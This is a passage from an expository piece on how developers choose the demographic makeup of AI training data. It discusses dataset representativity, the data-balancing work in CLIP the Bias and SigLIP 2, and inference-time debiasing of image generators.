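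The legal argument mainly concerns decisions such as who gets a loan, so it doesn't directly apply to how an image generator draws an executive. The moral argument applies more widely. A developer who knows that a dataset underrepresents women and then restores their share to exactly that level has made a choice, even without explicitly judging what is fair.

### Choosing the makeup directly

*Representation Matters* (2021) treats a dataset's composition as a design choice that should depend on what the model has to do. Agreeing on that choice is difficult. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), a tool for adjusting the people in generated images, offers equal shares, US demographics or a mix the user specifies. Each is defensible, but a model used in India would have little reason to follow US demographics.

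The right distribution may also depend on what the model is used for. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a bank. A model that predicts the bank's decisions should include the bank's biases, because otherwise its predictions will be wrong, but a model that helps the bank make decisions probably should not. A general-purpose model has to do both with a single training set.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) describes another ambiguity in the word "representative", which can mean that a dataset mirrors a population or that it covers the full range of inputs a model may meet. Mirroring the population would give a dialect with few speakers a small share of the data, perhaps too small to learn from. Coverage would require enough examples for the model to understand the dialect, however few people speak it. Coverage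 seems the better aim for language models if understanding a dialect matters more than writing in it.

Developers can already train on a chosen makeup. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, balanced the training data of CLIP-style models towards a target that the developer sets. They measure the remaining imbalance as

$$\max_k\,\big|\pi_k-E[s_k]\big|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share wanted for group $k$ and $E[s_k]$ is its share of the data. The formula works with any of the targets above. In the example with 10,000 people, the filter's mistakes leave an imbalance of 0.034 if $\pi$ is 50% for women and 0.013 if it is 47.9%.

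Their method removed about 10% of the examples and reduced the models' bias. It tended to improve image classification but worsen performance at matching images to captions, although better data and a better model design seemed to prevent this loss. When they also tried to separate gender from related objects such as briefcases, the models became less likely to associate unrelated images with one gender, but the link between gender and occupation got worse. The team suspects that the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones. Adding more fairness targets may therefore worsen results on the most important ones.

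The team also found that a short final phase on balanced data greatly reduced a model's general preference for men, while links between gender and occupation weakened only gradually, in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data. The gender skew in OpenAI's images of chief executives was an example of such a link, and OpenAI's remedy was further training. If image generators behave like these models, that training may have reduced the general preference for men more than it weakened the links between gender and particular jobs.

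Google DeepMind used the same balancing techniques for SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's tendency to associate random objects with one gender fell from 35.5% in the previous version to 7.3%. DeepMind also changed much else about the training, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement. Differences in accuracy between income levels and regions hardly shrank.

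A developer doesn't have to make every such choice before pretraining. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts the numerical representation of a prompt during image generation to control the proportions in which groups appear. It mainly aims for equal proportions but allows others, so different users could get different proportions from one model. This suits a prompt like "a ceo", because the generator's training data included many images of women and of offices. It is less likely to help with a dialect or scientific subject that a filter has almost eliminated, because the model may not have learned enough about it for such adjustments to work.
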